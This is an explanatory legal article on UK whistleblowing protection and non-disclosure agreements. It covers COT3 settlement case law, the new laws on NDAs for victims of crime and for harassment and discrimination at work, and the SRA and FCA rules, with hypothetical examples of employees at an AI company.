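A worker may settle a claim about one detriment and then suffer another for the same disclosure. Two appeals have dealt with this, both involving COT3 agreements, and the employer won each time.

Sara Ajaz, a doctor at Homerton University Hospital in London, brought a claim in 2017 based on nine disclosures. She settled it in February 2018 and kept her job. The COT3 included a plan to help her return to clinical practice. She later alleged that three consultants had refused to cooperate with the plan because of the same disclosures, and she brought new claims in 2021.

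In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Sara Ajaz v Homerton University Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2023), the judge held that the wording of Ajaz's COT3, a settlement agreement made through Acas, prevented her new whistleblowing claims. Withdrawing her 2017 claim did not in itself prevent them, because they were about different detriments. But she had promised in the COT3 not to "reactivate" the "issues/complaints" in the 2017 case, and she could not win the new claims without reopening one of those issues, which was whether her disclosures were protected. The COT3 also preserved her rights under the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, but the judge read this as covering only further disclosures.

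Ajaz argued that the promise was void under section 43J because it treated her disclosures as though she had never made them. The judge disagreed, reasoning that Ajaz remained free to make new disclosures and to repeat the old ones. She had given up the right to argue again about whether the original nine were protected.

Anne Darlington taught babies and toddlers at Hargrave Park, a school run by Islington council in London. She raised a safeguarding issue, complained to the schools inspectorate Ofsted, and left in May 2021. In July, Westbourne, a nursery also run by the council, offered her a job. It withdrew the offer in August after Hargrave Park gave her an unsatisfactory reference, and she blamed the reference on her disclosures. She applied again on 13 September, and a week later she signed a COT3 settlement under which the school replaced the reference with a favourable one. Westbourne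 turned her down again in October. The council said she lacked experience with children under three.

Darlington claimed that the real reason was her disclosures at Hargrave Park. No tribunal has decided whether she was right, because the COT3 ended the case first. It covered claims that she "has or may have in the future", including claims "from events occurring after this agreement". In *Mrs A Darlington v London Borough of Islington*, the Employment Tribunal judge wrote that "a bad deal is still a deal" and noted that Darlington, who represented herself before the tribunal, had not asked for narrower terms.

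In *Darlington v London Borough of Islington* (2026), Lord Fairley, president of the Employment Appeal Tribunal, dismissed Darlington's appeal. He held that she and the council had meant their agreement to settle every claim, present or future, arising from her allegation that she had made protected disclosures at Hargrave Park. Her barrister had argued that this reading would let the council victimise her for the rest of her career and even stop her from challenging a parking ticket. But Lord Fairley found that a further complaint based on the same disclosures was foreseeable. Both sides knew when they signed that she had reapplied to the council, and they had to be taken to know that a worker can claim against a former employer for a later detriment.

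No further appeal appears to have been reported. The judgment does not mention section 43J, so *Ajaz* remains the fuller authority on that point. Lord Fairley also did not accept that the settlement gave the council immunity from every possible claim. His reasoning concerns disclosures that the parties were already disputing when they settled.

The same words would probably have failed in a settlement agreement. Darlington's COT3 referred to "claims under" the 1996 Act without mentioning whistleblowing or section 47B, and Lady Justice Smith rejected that drafting in *Hinton*. Lord Malcolm thought it odd that a COT3 might achieve more than an agreement made with legal advice, but on this point a COT3 still does.

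### A disclosure in March and a reference in November

Suppose a maintenance engineer at a warehouse in Leeds tells the manager on 10 March 2026 that supervisors are signing off crane inspections that nobody has done. The manager stops the engineer's overtime in April. On 30 June the engineer leaves with £15,000 under a valid settlement agreement that names section 47B and contains an agreed reference. On 8 September the engineer gives the same information to the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator. On 16 November a prospective employer asks for a reference. The manager ignores the agreed text and calls the engineer disloyal, and the engineer loses the job offer.

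If both reports meet the tests for a protected disclosure, the result depends on how far the waiver extends:

| Act or claim | Waiver covers only claims arising by 30 June | Waiver also covers later detriment for the March disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claim for the overtime lost in April | Ended | Ended |
| Report to the regulator in September | The engineer is free to make it | The engineer is free to make it |
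| Claim that the reference was punishment for the March disclosure | Survives, unless the agreement also settles whether that disclosure was protected | Probably ended |
| Claim that the reference was punishment for the September disclosure | Survives | Probably survives |
| Claim that the manager broke the promise of an agreed reference | Survives | Survives |

Against the claim based on the September disclosure, the employer would rely on *Ajaz* and argue that the engineer was only repeating information whose status the parties had settled in June. But a report to a regulator is a separate disclosure with its own tests, and the parties could not have been disputing in June whether it was protected. The engineer had left by September, but the law also covers former workers. The judge in *Ajaz* said only that repeated disclosures "may or may not be protected", which leaves the engineer's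 argument open.

Proof is likely to be harder, because the engineer would need to show that the September report, and not just the old quarrel, influenced the reference. If the engineer contacted the regulator anonymously, the manager may not have known about the report, in which case the claim fails.

Chris Day, a junior doctor, settled a whistleblowing case against an NHS trust in 2018 after giving evidence. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, he received no compensation, only the trust's agreement not to pursue him for costs. He later claimed that the trust's statements after the settlement were a further detriment. In *Day v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2025), the Employment Appeal Tribunal found errors in the lower tribunal's reasoning but dismissed his appeal because his disclosures had not materially influenced the trust's actions.

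The engineer's simplest claim is for breach of contract, which does not depend on the manager's motive. The COT3s in *Ajaz* and *Darlington* preserved claims to enforce the agreement. The engineer is unlikely to have a whistleblowing claim against the company that withdrew the offer. External job applicants have very little protection outside the NHS, as the law firm BDBF's *Court of Appeal confirms that whistleblowing protection for job applicants* explains.

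### Does this weaken section 43J?

The reading of section 43J in *Ajaz* is hard to fault, since the COT3 left Ajaz free to disclose her concerns again. But that freedom is worth less to a worker deciding whether to speak if the employer can then retaliate without liability.

The risk is greatest for people who stay with the employer or may need to return. The law firm Chattertons' *Settled law* notes that in some occupations one large employer may be the only realistic option, and that *Darlington* will help councils and the NHS in particular. A nursery teacher who settles with one council school may find that the council can hold her old disclosures against her whenever she applies to another. She could still bring other claims, such as for discrimination, but not one that depends on those disclosures.

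The opposing argument is that settlements should be final. "Certainty is vital in this part of the law," Lord Justice Mummery wrote in *Hinton*. Homerton disputed that eight of Ajaz's nine disclosures were protected. If she could rely on all nine again after every new disagreement, the trust would eventually have to fight the case it had settled. Employers would then offer less or refuse to settle, and workers with uncertain cases would lose the chance to be paid without proving them.

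That is a good reason to let the parties settle a past dispute, but a weaker reason to let an employer pay to avoid liability for retaliation it has not yet committed. Neither side can value such a claim sensibly, because nobody knows whether the retaliation will be a lukewarm reference or the end of a career. Lord Malcolm answered that the worker has independent advice. That answer has some force for settlement agreements, but none for a COT3 signed without a lawyer.

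Section 43J would be in more serious trouble if a waiver could cover disclosures that the worker has not yet made. An employer might try this:

> The Employee waives all future claims under section 47B, whenever the disclosure is made.

The term identifies the type of claim and plainly extends to the future, so it seems to meet Lord Malcolm's test. The engineer could then call the regulator in September, and the employer would be free to punish the call in November. A tribunal could avoid this result by limiting the waiver to disclosures already in dispute, as Lord Fairley did in *Darlington*. It could also hold, with some support from the Court of Appeal's remarks in Rogerson's case, that the term has the effect of precluding a disclosure. No reported decision appears to deal with such a term.

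Workers can avoid much of this by negotiating. Both COT3s listed claims that the worker kept, such as those for accrued pension rights. A worker who expects to deal with the same employer again could ask to add an exception for any detriment that happens after the date of the agreement. The exception should expressly include detriment for old disclosures, because Ajaz's more general carve-out did not preserve her claims.

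## What do the newer laws on crime, harassment and discrimination add?

The newer laws let people talk about what someone did to them, or in front of them, without having to show that it concerns the public. Under section 43J, a worker who tells a sister or a friend about an assault at the office is safe only if the conversation meets the tests for a protected disclosure, and it usually will not. The newer laws cover such conversations, but only when they are about crime, harassment or discrimination, so they seldom help someone worried about an unsafe AI system.

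### Whom a victim of crime can tell today

Section 17 of the Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 has been fully in force since 1 October 2025, in England and Wales only. It makes a term in an agreement void to the extent that it would stop a victim of crime from giving information about the crime to certain people for certain purposes. It applies to any agreement, so it also protects people whom section 43J does not, such as a tenant who has signed an agreement with a landlord or a patient who has signed one with a private clinic.

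A victim is someone harmed as a direct result of conduct that is a criminal offence in England and Wales. The harm can be physical, mental, emotional or financial. The victim need not have told the police, and the UK government's guidance confirms that no investigation or conviction is required. A reasonable belief that one is a victim is enough. Direct witnesses also count as victims if the crime harmed them, but someone who only hears about it the next day does not.

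The section lists the people a victim can tell and the purpose for which the victim can tell them:

| Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Police and other bodies that investigate or prosecute crime, such as the Serious Fraud Office | To help them investigate or prosecute |
| A regulated lawyer | To get legal advice |
| A member of a regulated profession, such as a paramedic or social worker | To get professional support |
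| A victim support service | To get its support |
| The regulator of a profession, such as the General Medical Council | To co-operate with the regulator |
| The victim's child, parent or partner | To get support |
| The Criminal Injuries Compensation Authority | To claim compensation |
| A court or tribunal | To challenge the authority's decision on a claim |

A victim can also speak to someone who receives information on a listed recipient's behalf, such as a law firm's receptionist or a police interpreter.

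Section 17 protects a victim's disclosure only if it is made to the right kind of person and for the right purpose. A retired lawyer does not qualify, because nobody regulates them. Neither does a brother or a close friend, and the guidance warns that a victim who confides in one may be in breach of contract. A victim can answer a professional regulator's questions but, on the government's reading, cannot use section 17 to initiate a report about a doctor to the regulator. This restriction matters less than it seems to, because the same guidance accepts that judges have long refused to let an NDA stop anyone from reporting an offence to the police or an appropriate regulator.

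The last two rows of the table date from 12 December 2025. The original section did not mention the compensation authority, which pays people injured by violent crime in Great Britain or by terrorism abroad. According to Westminster Brief's *Draft Victims and Prisoners Act 2024 (Permitted Disclosures) Regulations 2025*, a transcript of the Commons debate, ministers wanted victims to be able to disclose what they needed at every stage of a claim, including the few claims that reach the courts. The regulations also widened the definition of a lawyer to include foreign lawyers registered with the Law Society.

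Section 17 does not protect a disclosure whose primary purpose is to release the information to the public. Because journalists are not on the list, this exclusion mainly affects victims who try to go public through someone who is on it. The guidance gives the example of a victim who talks to a lawyer so that the lawyer can act as a spokesperson. A victim who mainly wants advice, and has only a vague idea of going to the newspapers later, should still be protected.

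Ministers can add recipients by regulation, but they cannot extend the section to people who are not victims. They can also extend it to terms that impose "an obligation or liability in connection with a permitted disclosure", but do not appear to have done so. This power suggests that its drafters doubted whether a term "precludes" a disclosure if it makes a victim liable for speaking but does not forbid it. An employer could cite the power, as it could the Irish Act, to argue for a narrow reading of section 43J.

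### Any listener, any purpose

Less than three weeks after section 17 came into force, the government announced that it would replace the section. The press release, *Victims freed from silence under NDA reform* (2025), called section 17 a temporary measure and promised that victims would be able to talk to friends, employers and journalists. Parliament passed the replacement in the Victims and Courts Act 2026, which is not yet in force.

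The new provision has no list of permitted recipients or purposes. According to *NDAs*, a briefing by the law firm Wiggin, it voids a term to the extent that it would stop a victim from making "an allegation of, or a disclosure of information relating to, relevant criminal conduct". It also drops the exclusion for publicity, as BDBF points out, so a victim could go to a newspaper specifically to get the story published.

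The word "allegation" is a useful addition because a victim who says only "he assaulted me" would not have to argue, as a whistleblower might, that this counts as information.

Victims will also be able to describe how "any other party to the agreement" responded to the crime or the allegation. Someone who has signed an NDA with an employer could say that the personnel department lost the complaint, or that the employer promoted the attacker. If the victim signed with the attacker personally, the employer is not a party, so this part of the provision does not cover its response. The victim would have to argue that the employer's response was itself information relating to the crime.

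According to the explanatory notes in the Ministry of Justice's *Victim and Courts Bill* (2025), the measure applies to NDAs "in any context" and binds the Crown, so government bodies must comply. It exempts a small group of specified agreements on national security grounds. It covers direct witnesses, as current law does.

### What counts as harassment or discrimination at work

Section 202A of the Employment Rights Act 1996, which is also not yet in force, will give similar protection to workers in England, Wales and Scotland. It will void a term in an agreement between a worker and an employer so far as the term prevents the worker from speaking about "relevant" harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded to it. The worker will be able to tell anyone and, unlike a whistleblower, will not need to believe that the disclosure is in the public interest.

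The definitions of discrimination and harassment come from the Equality Act 2010. In its April 2026 consultation paper, the UK government lists direct and indirect discrimination, failure to make reasonable adjustments for disabled people, unfavourable treatment connected with pregnancy, maternity or gender reassignment, and harassment, including sexual harassment. Ordinary bullying is not on the list. A manager who humiliates everyone equally is harassing them under the Act only if the conduct is sexual or relates to a characteristic such as race, sex or disability. The ban on NDAs at English universities is broader, because it covers complaints of any form of bullying.

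The paper's list also omits victimisation, the Equality Act's term for punishing someone who complains of discrimination. The omission may matter little in practice, because section 202A separately covers the employer's response to the complaint, and the punishment will often be part of that response.

Harassment or discrimination is "relevant" if it was carried out by the employer or a fellow worker of the person who signed the NDA, whoever the victim was. It is also relevant if the victim was the worker who signed or one of their fellow workers, whoever was responsible. An employee could therefore talk about a director who harassed a customer, or a customer who harassed a colleague. An employee who saw one customer harass another could not rely on the section.

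Section 202A leaves a gap for agency workers and people on secondment (a temporary posting to another organisation). If an AI company takes on a data specialist through an agency and asks the specialist to sign the company's own NDA, section 202A does not apply to that NDA, because the company is not the specialist's employer under the ordinary definition. The gap also affects the company's own staff. If an employee sees a customer harass the specialist, the employee's NDA may still require silence about it, because the specialist is not the employee's "fellow worker". Ministers are considering whether to close this gap later, and whether to cover trainee nurses and self-employed NHS practitioners as well.

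Sexual harassment was added to the whistleblowing list on 6 April 2026, so people in Great Britain no longer have to fit it under another heading. The other whistleblowing tests still exclude most conversations with friends. But because the amendment works through section 43J, it applies to old NDAs, while section 202A will not.

### Agreements that may still require silence

Both new laws allow ministers to exempt some NDAs, known as excepted agreements, for the sake of people who want confidentiality. Ministers have consulted only on the conditions for harassment and discrimination. They proposed that an NDA should be valid only if:

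- the harassment or discrimination has already happened, or someone alleges that it has;
- an independent adviser has told the worker in writing what the NDA means and what it cannot forbid;
- the agreement names the adviser, who must have indemnity insurance;
- the worker, after getting that advice, tells the employer in writing that they want the agreement;
- the worker can withdraw without penalty within 14 days of making it;
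- both sides get a written copy in a format they can use.

The government may change these proposals. The first would prevent an employment contract from silencing workers about harassment that has not yet happened. That would be a substantial change, since the contract is usually the first NDA a worker signs and the one they have least reason to question.

The requirement for a written preference is less convincing. Ministers were unsure whether to let employers suggest confidentiality. A ban would reduce the pressure on workers, but an employer's stray remark in a first meeting could then rule out an agreement that the worker later wanted. Some workers would also never learn that they could ask for one. The alternative is to let employers raise the subject and rely on the other conditions. But nothing in the proposals stops an employer from offering £40,000 with an NDA and £10,000 without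 one, and the paper accepts that employers may take confidentiality into account when they decide how much to offer. A worker who needs the money will write the required email, and it will look the same as an email from someone who wanted privacy all along.

The withdrawal period is a practical problem because many disputes settle at the last moment. The paper cites a survey of 500 human resources professionals by the law firm Birketts, which found that 62% of tribunal claims settle before the final hearing and about 24% on the day before it. If a worker settles the day before a hearing and withdraws ten days later, the tribunal must find a new date, perhaps a year or more away. The government therefore asked whether to shorten the period to seven or ten days or let workers waive it. A waiver would defeat the purpose of the period, since an employer could press the worker to sign it with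 the rest of the agreement.

It is also unclear whether withdrawal would cancel the whole settlement or only the NDA. If it cancels the whole settlement, the worker loses the money and has to pursue the original claim. If it cancels only the NDA, the worker keeps the money and can speak, so employers will presumably delay payment until the withdrawal period ends. New York gives complainants 21 days to consider an agreement and another seven to withdraw. The UK government thought a compulsory reflection period before signing was unnecessary if workers had to take advice anyway.

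COT3s need special treatment because a worker can agree to one without independent advice. Ministers asked whether the Acas conciliator could count as the independent adviser. That would keep conciliation quick and free, but a conciliator must stay impartial and so can hardly urge the worker to refuse a bad clause. Employers would not have to pay for a worker's own adviser, although many already contribute to the cost when they want a valid settlement agreement.

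The government was undecided about whether the silence should expire. In Prince Edward Island, Canada, it must have a set time limit, while in Ireland it lasts indefinitely unless the employee chooses otherwise. The paper raises the possibility of a three-year maximum. A limit would make it harder for an employer to hide a repeat offender for decades, but some workers want permanent privacy, and others might get less money for a shorter silence.

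Even a worker with a valid excepted agreement could make "permitted disclosures" under section 202A. The proposed list resembles the one in section 17, with some sensible additions. It includes siblings, grandparents, aunts and uncles, certain trade union representatives, tax advisers and Acas. Workers could also approach a regulator without waiting for its questions. Friends are not on the list because ministers could not find a workable definition, but the parties could agree to name a friend in the NDA. Ministers left open whether workers could tell a prospective employer why they left their last job. Journalists are not on the list either, so a worker with an excepted agreement could go to the press only by meeting the whistleblowing tests.

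### January 2027 and the promise of "complete freedom"

When the consultation opened in April, ministers told Parliament they expected the NDA regulations to come into force in 2027 (Hansard (2026)). The official timetable, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Implementing the Plan to Make Work Pay and Employment Rights Act* (2026), gave the same year. On 24 November, the Prime Minister's Office narrowed the date to January 2027 for both new rules. It also said the government would set out next steps in 2027 for people outside the workplace, "including for freelancers and fans".

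The MP Layla Moran had asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, for such a change in Parliament a week earlier. She welcomed the speed of the response but added that "a commitment is one thing, making it happen is" another (Moran (2026), in *NDAs must never be used to silence victims*). Her caution is fair, because the new rule for crime victims and section 202A both need regulations to bring them into force. By 5 December 2026 the government did not appear to have published commencement regulations for either rule, a response to the consultation or the final conditions for excepted agreements. Anyone drafting a settlement for early January therefore cannot be sure which law will apply to it.

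The announcement promised crime victims "complete freedom over who they speak to", even if they sign an NDA, and did not mention excepted agreements. That promise is hard to reconcile with such agreements once ministers use their power to make exceptions. A victim who signs an excepted agreement could speak only to a limited list of people, much as victims can under section 17 today. The October 2025 announcement was worded more carefully, saying that ministers would allow exceptions only in "limited, legitimate circumstances".

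An agreement can be exempt only if it meets conditions set in regulations, so the promise would be closest to the truth if the government started the new laws on time but missed its deadline for the regulations. If the laws start in January and the regulations follow in the summer, every NDA made in between would be void to the extent that it stopped victims from speaking about the crime, or workers from speaking about relevant harassment, even if they wanted to sign it.

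Section 202A might not be as bad for people who want privacy as it sounds, because it voids only terms that restrict the worker. Someone who has suffered harassment and wants to keep it quiet needs the employer to promise silence, which the employer could still do, and the worker could choose not to discuss it. Workers would lose out if they want to be paid for their silence, or if their employer refuses to promise anything unless they do too. Some of them have a reasonable case. But a worker's possible wish for confidentiality is a better reason to bind the employer than to bind the worker.

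Conditions for NDAs about crime will also be harder to write than those for NDAs about harassment at work. BDBF doubts that all of the workplace proposals would suit NDAs between people such as neighbours or former partners. Even when an NDA is void, other laws such as the Official Secrets Act 1989 still apply, and a victim who publicly names an attacker may have to defend a libel claim.

### Which agreements each rule reaches

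The date on an NDA now matters a great deal. A worker can make protected disclosures whatever the date, and the table shows what the newer laws add, assuming that both new rules start in January and apply only to later agreements:

| NDA signed | Victims and direct witnesses of crime (England and Wales) | Harassment and discrimination at work (England, Wales and Scotland) |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 October 2025 | Nothing | Nothing |
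| 1 October to 11 December 2025 | Section 17, without the compensation authority or the courts that review its decisions | Nothing |
| 12 December 2025 until the new rules start | Section 17 in full | Nothing |
| After the new rules start | Disclosures to anyone, unless the agreement is excepted | Disclosures to anyone, unless the agreement is excepted |

The consultation paper says that section 202A, which covers harassment and discrimination, will not apply to existing agreements. The cut-off for crime is less clear. Section 17 does not mention the date of the agreement, and the limit to NDAs signed from October 2025 comes from the government's guidance. The guidance is probably right, since courts are reluctant to read a new law as changing old contracts unless Parliament has made that plain. The November announcement limits the workplace rule to "all new NDAs" but sets no such limit for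 crime victims. If the new crime rule applies only to new agreements, the commencement regulations will need to say what happens to NDAs from the 15 months or so in which section 17 was the law, so that its repeal does not leave those victims with less protection than they have now.

Most people who work for AI companies in the UK today signed their employment contracts too early for section 202A to apply. Suppose one of them signs a settlement agreement next spring which says that the worker "will continue to observe the confidentiality terms of the employment contract". Section 202A should void that sentence so far as it covers harassment, but the employer could reply that the original promise, from 2024, still binds the worker. A tribunal or court might well dislike this argument, particularly if the settlement replaces earlier agreements, but the worker could avoid it by asking for a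 line in the settlement releasing them from any older promise of silence about harassment or discrimination. It is also unclear whether a pay rise or a change of job title after January turns an old contract into a new agreement.

### Three cases at an AI company

In a hypothetical example, three people work in the London office of an AI company. Each has a contract with the UK company that forbids disclosing "any information about the Company". Whether the rules apply to an NDA with a US parent is a separate question.

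A researcher keeps getting sexual messages from their manager. When the researcher complains, the personnel department moves them to another team and takes no action against the manager. In November 2026 the researcher leaves with a settlement agreement that forbids any discussion of the matter.

Section 202A will never apply to this settlement. The researcher can still make protected disclosures about the harassment, and the public interest would be easier to show if the manager had done the same to other people. If the messages amounted to a crime and harmed the researcher, section 17 would also let the researcher talk to their partner, a counsellor or the police, but probably not to a friend or a reporter.

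If the researcher signed the same settlement after section 202A came into force, and it was not an excepted agreement, the researcher could tell anyone about the messages and about the decision to move the victim rather than the manager. The company therefore has some reason to settle such complaints before January, and the researcher has a reason to wait.

Suppose an engineer who joined in November 2025 sees a senior colleague punch a technician in the server room, and has been distressed and sleeping badly since. That could well count as harm, in which case the engineer is a victim under the Act and can talk to the police, a therapist from a victim support service or a parent. The engineer cannot rely on section 17 to tell a flatmate, and an employee who arrived after the ambulance and only heard the story cannot rely on it either.

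The new crime rule would let the engineer tell the flatmate or a newspaper, and describe how the company dealt with the attacker, but only if the rule applies to an NDA from 2025. Section 202A is unlikely to help, because a punch is not harassment under the Equality Act unless it is related to a characteristic such as race or disability. If the punch had happened in the company's Edinburgh office, the engineer probably could not use section 17, which depends on an offence in England and Wales.

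A second engineer is tracing a billing error and finds that sales staff have charged customers for computing time that nobody used. Their emails leave little doubt that this was deliberate. This is the most serious of the three cases for the public, but the newer laws do nothing for the engineer. The customers are the victims. The engineer lost no money, was not there when the fraud took place, and does not become a victim by finding proof of it.

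The engineer has to rely on section 43J, which has no such requirement. Changing the dates makes no difference here, because the new crime rule also protects only victims and direct witnesses.

The answer could change if the company had used the false revenue to persuade staff to buy its shares, and the engineer had paid £5,000 for some. The engineer might then reasonably believe that they were a victim of fraud. Strangely, a colleague who found the same emails but bought no shares would have less freedom to talk about them.

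### Why a safety concern seldom fits

Unlike the third engineer, a researcher with a safety concern often has no evidence of a crime. Suppose tests show that a model helps users plan attacks, and the company intends to release it anyway. Nobody has yet suffered harm from an offence, so there is no victim. If someone later uses the model to commit a crime, the people it hurts will be victims, but the researcher who predicted it will not. The new laws cover what has already happened to a person, whereas most safety warnings are about what may happen to other people. The researcher therefore has to rely on the whistleblowing rules and their list of wrongdoing.

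A concern about bias is the main exception, and section 202A might help there more than its drafters intended. Relevant discrimination includes discrimination by the employer, even if the victim does not work for it. Suppose the company uses its own model to screen job applicants, and an engineer who joins after the section takes effect finds that the model rejects disabled people unfairly. Under the consultation paper's definition, the company appears to be discriminating, and its NDA could not stop the engineer from telling anyone, including a journalist. The engineer would not need to go to a regulator first or show that the disclosure was reasonable.

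The protection would cover information about the discrimination and the company's response to it, but not obviously the model's source code or test results on unrelated subjects. It would also depend on who was using the model. If the company sold the same system to a bank, and the bank used it to turn away disabled customers, neither the bank as discriminator nor the customers as victims would have the necessary link to the engineer's employer, unless the AI company was itself legally responsible for the discrimination. Without that link, the engineer would again have to argue that the report was a protected disclosure.

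## What do regulators require of settlement agreements and the lawyers who draft them?

Section 43J doesn't require an employer to tell a worker that part of a confidentiality clause is void. The regulators of lawyers and banks are stricter. In England and Wales, a solicitor who uses an NDA to deter someone from reporting wrongdoing risks disciplinary action. A bank must state in its settlement agreements that the worker can still make protected disclosures. An AI company usually has no such duty, but the solicitors it employs or hires are accountable to their own regulator for what they draft.

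### What solicitors may not do with an NDA

The main document is the SRA's *Use of non disclosure agreements (NDAs)* (2018), a warning notice last updated on 6 August 2024. The binding rules are in the SRA's codes of conduct, and the SRA takes the notice into account when it decides whether someone has broken them. Paragraph 7.5 of the code for solicitors bars them from trying to prevent anyone from giving information to the SRA, or to any other body that regulates, investigates or prosecutes in the public interest. Solicitors must also not take unfair advantage of anyone, and must promptly report serious breaches of the rules, including their own.

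The notice covers anyone the SRA regulates who negotiates, drafts, advises on, enforces or is a party to an NDA. That includes in-house solicitors, foreign lawyers registered with the SRA, and law firms that settle with their own staff. It applies to confidentiality terms in any kind of agreement, so solicitors who draft employment contracts or equity award agreements must follow it too.

In the SRA's view, a solicitor uses an NDA improperly by trying to prevent, impede or deter a person from:

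- reporting an offence to a law enforcement agency;
- co-operating with a criminal investigation or prosecution;
- reporting misconduct to the SRA, or making an equivalent report to another regulator;
- making a protected disclosure;
- making a disclosure that the law requires;
- speaking properly about the agreement, or the events behind it, to advisers who owe a duty of confidentiality, such as lawyers, tax advisers, doctors and counsellors.

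The SRA can discipline a solicitor over a term that only makes disclosure expensive, because its wording includes "deter". It can do so without deciding whether section 43J makes the term void.

The SRA also bars solicitors from using warranties, indemnities or clawbacks (terms that make the worker repay money) that are designed to inhibit permitted disclosures improperly, or that have that effect. Its example is a settlement that requires the worker to warrant that they know of no reason to make a permitted disclosure, with a clawback if the warranty is false. Even if a court held the warranty valid against the worker, the SRA could still discipline the solicitor for drafting it.

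A solicitor also must not propose a clause they know to be unenforceable, or give the other side the impression that an NDA forbids permitted reports. A blanket promise never to disclose "any information about the Company" gives that impression to a worker who does not know about section 43J. The rule on unenforceable clauses covers clauses that later laws make void. Once section 202A is in force, a solicitor who knowingly drafts a void ban on discussing harassment will break the SRA's rules, even though the notice does not mention that section.

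The SRA is concerned with solicitors' tactics as well as the wording of agreements. It objects to solicitors setting artificial deadlines, threatening litigation over a clause they know to be unenforceable, discouraging the other side from taking legal advice, and stopping people from keeping a copy of what they signed. A client's instructions don't excuse improper conduct, and if the client insists on it, the solicitor has to consider whether to stop acting for them.

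The worker's solicitor must also explain clearly what the NDA allows and forbids, keep a record of that advice, and say at the outset if the fee will not cover a full review. The SRA expects the solicitor to raise a doubtful clause with the other side first, and to report serious concerns.

### What the SRA found in practice

For its *Thematic Review* (2023), the SRA surveyed 150 firms that did employment work and visited 25 of them to interview lawyers and read files. Most of the NDAs complied with the warning notice, and the SRA found no direct evidence that solicitors had deliberately drafted them to stop people reporting misconduct. The lack of evidence is only partly reassuring, because a lawyer with that intention would be unlikely to record it in a file that the regulator might read.

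Carelessness was easier to find. One firm had three old templates with no exceptions for protected disclosures or for reports to regulators or the police. At a large firm, a lawyer copied an out-of-date template from an old file to settle with an employee accused of a serious crime. The agreement did not expressly allow disclosure to the police, and the parties signed it on the day the lawyer drafted it. Another agreement would have required a worker who broke it in any way to repay the whole settlement and their notice pay, and to pay the employer's legal costs.

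About 64% of the lawyers interviewed knew of the warning notice, but some wrongly thought it did not apply when both sides had lawyers. Of the 25 firms, 21 used templates and only three gave specific training on NDAs. The SRA wrote that just six had ever questioned whether a client needed an NDA, but a table in the same review shows 19 saying yes and six saying no.

Workers usually had little time or money to challenge the wording. Employers typically gave them seven days to sign and contributed between £250 and £750 towards legal advice. One employee, dismissed for poor performance, received a one-page agreement with a clause that allowed them to talk only to close family and professional advisers. Their solicitor negotiated more money but left the clause unchanged. The file contained no sign that the solicitor had discussed the scope of the clause with the client.

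Another firm told its client not to challenge a non-disparagement clause that was probably too broad to enforce, because the employer might replace it with an enforceable one. The advice was shrewd for that client, but it only helps a worker who remembers it years later and trusts it, and the employer can keep offering the same clause to people with less careful lawyers.

Solicitors see one another's drafts, so they are well placed to report bad ones to the SRA. Only 14 of the 150 firms had ever raised a concern with another firm about an unethical or unenforceable clause, and three of those had reported it to the SRA. One lawyer described sending the warning notice to an employer that wanted a blanket NDA. The employer would not sign without it and the worker wanted the deal, so the lawyer recorded the objection on the adviser's certificate.

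The review probably understates the problem, because employers often draft settlements themselves and negotiate them directly with workers. The SRA saw these agreements only when a worker took one to a law firm it visited.

### What happens to solicitors who break the rules

The best-known prosecution concerned a 1998 settlement and ended without a verdict. Zelda Perkins, who worked for Harvey Weinstein's film company Miramax, and a colleague who alleged that Weinstein had sexually assaulted her settled their claims for £250,000. The law firm Allen & Overy acted for Weinstein and the company. RollOnFriday reported that the agreement required Perkins to get a confidentiality agreement from any doctor she saw about the incident. She also had to give Mark Mansell, a partner at the firm, 48 hours' written notice before making any disclosure required by law, though in criminal proceedings this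 applied only where reasonably practicable.

About two decades later, the SRA took Mansell to the independent Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal. According to the SRA's statement on the outcome, *Solicitors Regulation Authority v Solicitor Z*, the regulator argued that the agreement purported to restrict the women's ability to go to the police, co-operate with a prosecution and get medical treatment. Mansell argued that the agreement, properly read, did none of these things. The tribunal found a case to answer but did not decide who was right. Medical experts for both sides largely agreed that a trial would put Mansell's life at significant risk, so the tribunal stayed (halted) the case over the SRA's objections.

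Legal Futures' *Prosecution of A&O partner over Weinstein NDA stayed* adds that the tribunal thought it unsatisfactory for Mansell to keep practising when he could not face a disciplinary hearing. The tribunal rejected his argument that the prosecution was politically motivated. His solicitors said that the SRA should never have brought the case and pointed to his unblemished 30-year career.

The dispute over how to read the agreement would matter less today. Under the current notice, the SRA could object that a clause gave the person signing it the impression that they could not report to the police, even if a solicitor argued that a careful reading allows it.

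Most other cases have ended mildly. Over a period starting in January 2023, the SRA issued 11 letters of advice, six warnings, six rebukes and one fine for NDA misconduct, according to Legal Futures' *SRA takes action in 24 cases of alleged NDA misuse*. Some alleged breaches of paragraph 7.5 do reach the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, including cases against solicitors who are not employment lawyers. In *Austen* (2025), a solicitor who had mainly handled civil litigation and debt recovery admitted breaching the paragraph and the principles on integrity and public trust.

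The SRA may now find it harder to prove such cases. After a court ruling this year, firms that give documents to the SRA must leave out legally privileged material. This will probably hamper investigations, according to Legal Futures' *The SRA and privileged material* (2026). The SRA can still read a signed NDA, but the best evidence that a solicitor knew a clause was unenforceable may be an email to the client, which is likely to be privileged. The SRA plans to ask for permission to appeal directly to the Supreme Court, according to Law360's *SRA Takes Carter-Ruck Privilege Fight To Top UK Court*.

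Sarah Rapson, the SRA's chief executive, promised action against misconduct in the November 2026 statement that So quotes. She said that a client's interests are "never a justification for silencing people who have a legitimate issue to raise", and listed the improper use of NDAs, intimidation and the misuse of litigation as abuses of power. The statement set no new rule, and the 2024 notice remains the best guide to what the SRA will treat as misconduct.

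Workers can complain to the SRA. It was not a "prescribed person" under whistleblowing law at the time of its 2023 review, but the SRA wrote in its 2026 response to the government's NDA consultation that it is now designated under the Public Interest Disclosure Act. A worker who reports a solicitor to it may therefore qualify for the easier route for disclosures to regulators, if the report meets the other tests. The worker would not receive compensation from a finding against the solicitor.

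### What banks and insurers must write

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms across the UK, imposes its rule on the employer rather than the lawyer. *SYSC 18.5 Settlement agreements with workers* (2016) requires a firm to include a term in any settlement agreement with a worker making clear that nothing in the agreement prevents a protected disclosure. The text has not changed since 7 September 2016. The rule binds mainly banks, building societies, large investment firms and insurers. Other regulated firms may adopt the FCA's whistleblowing chapter as good practice and tailor it to their size.

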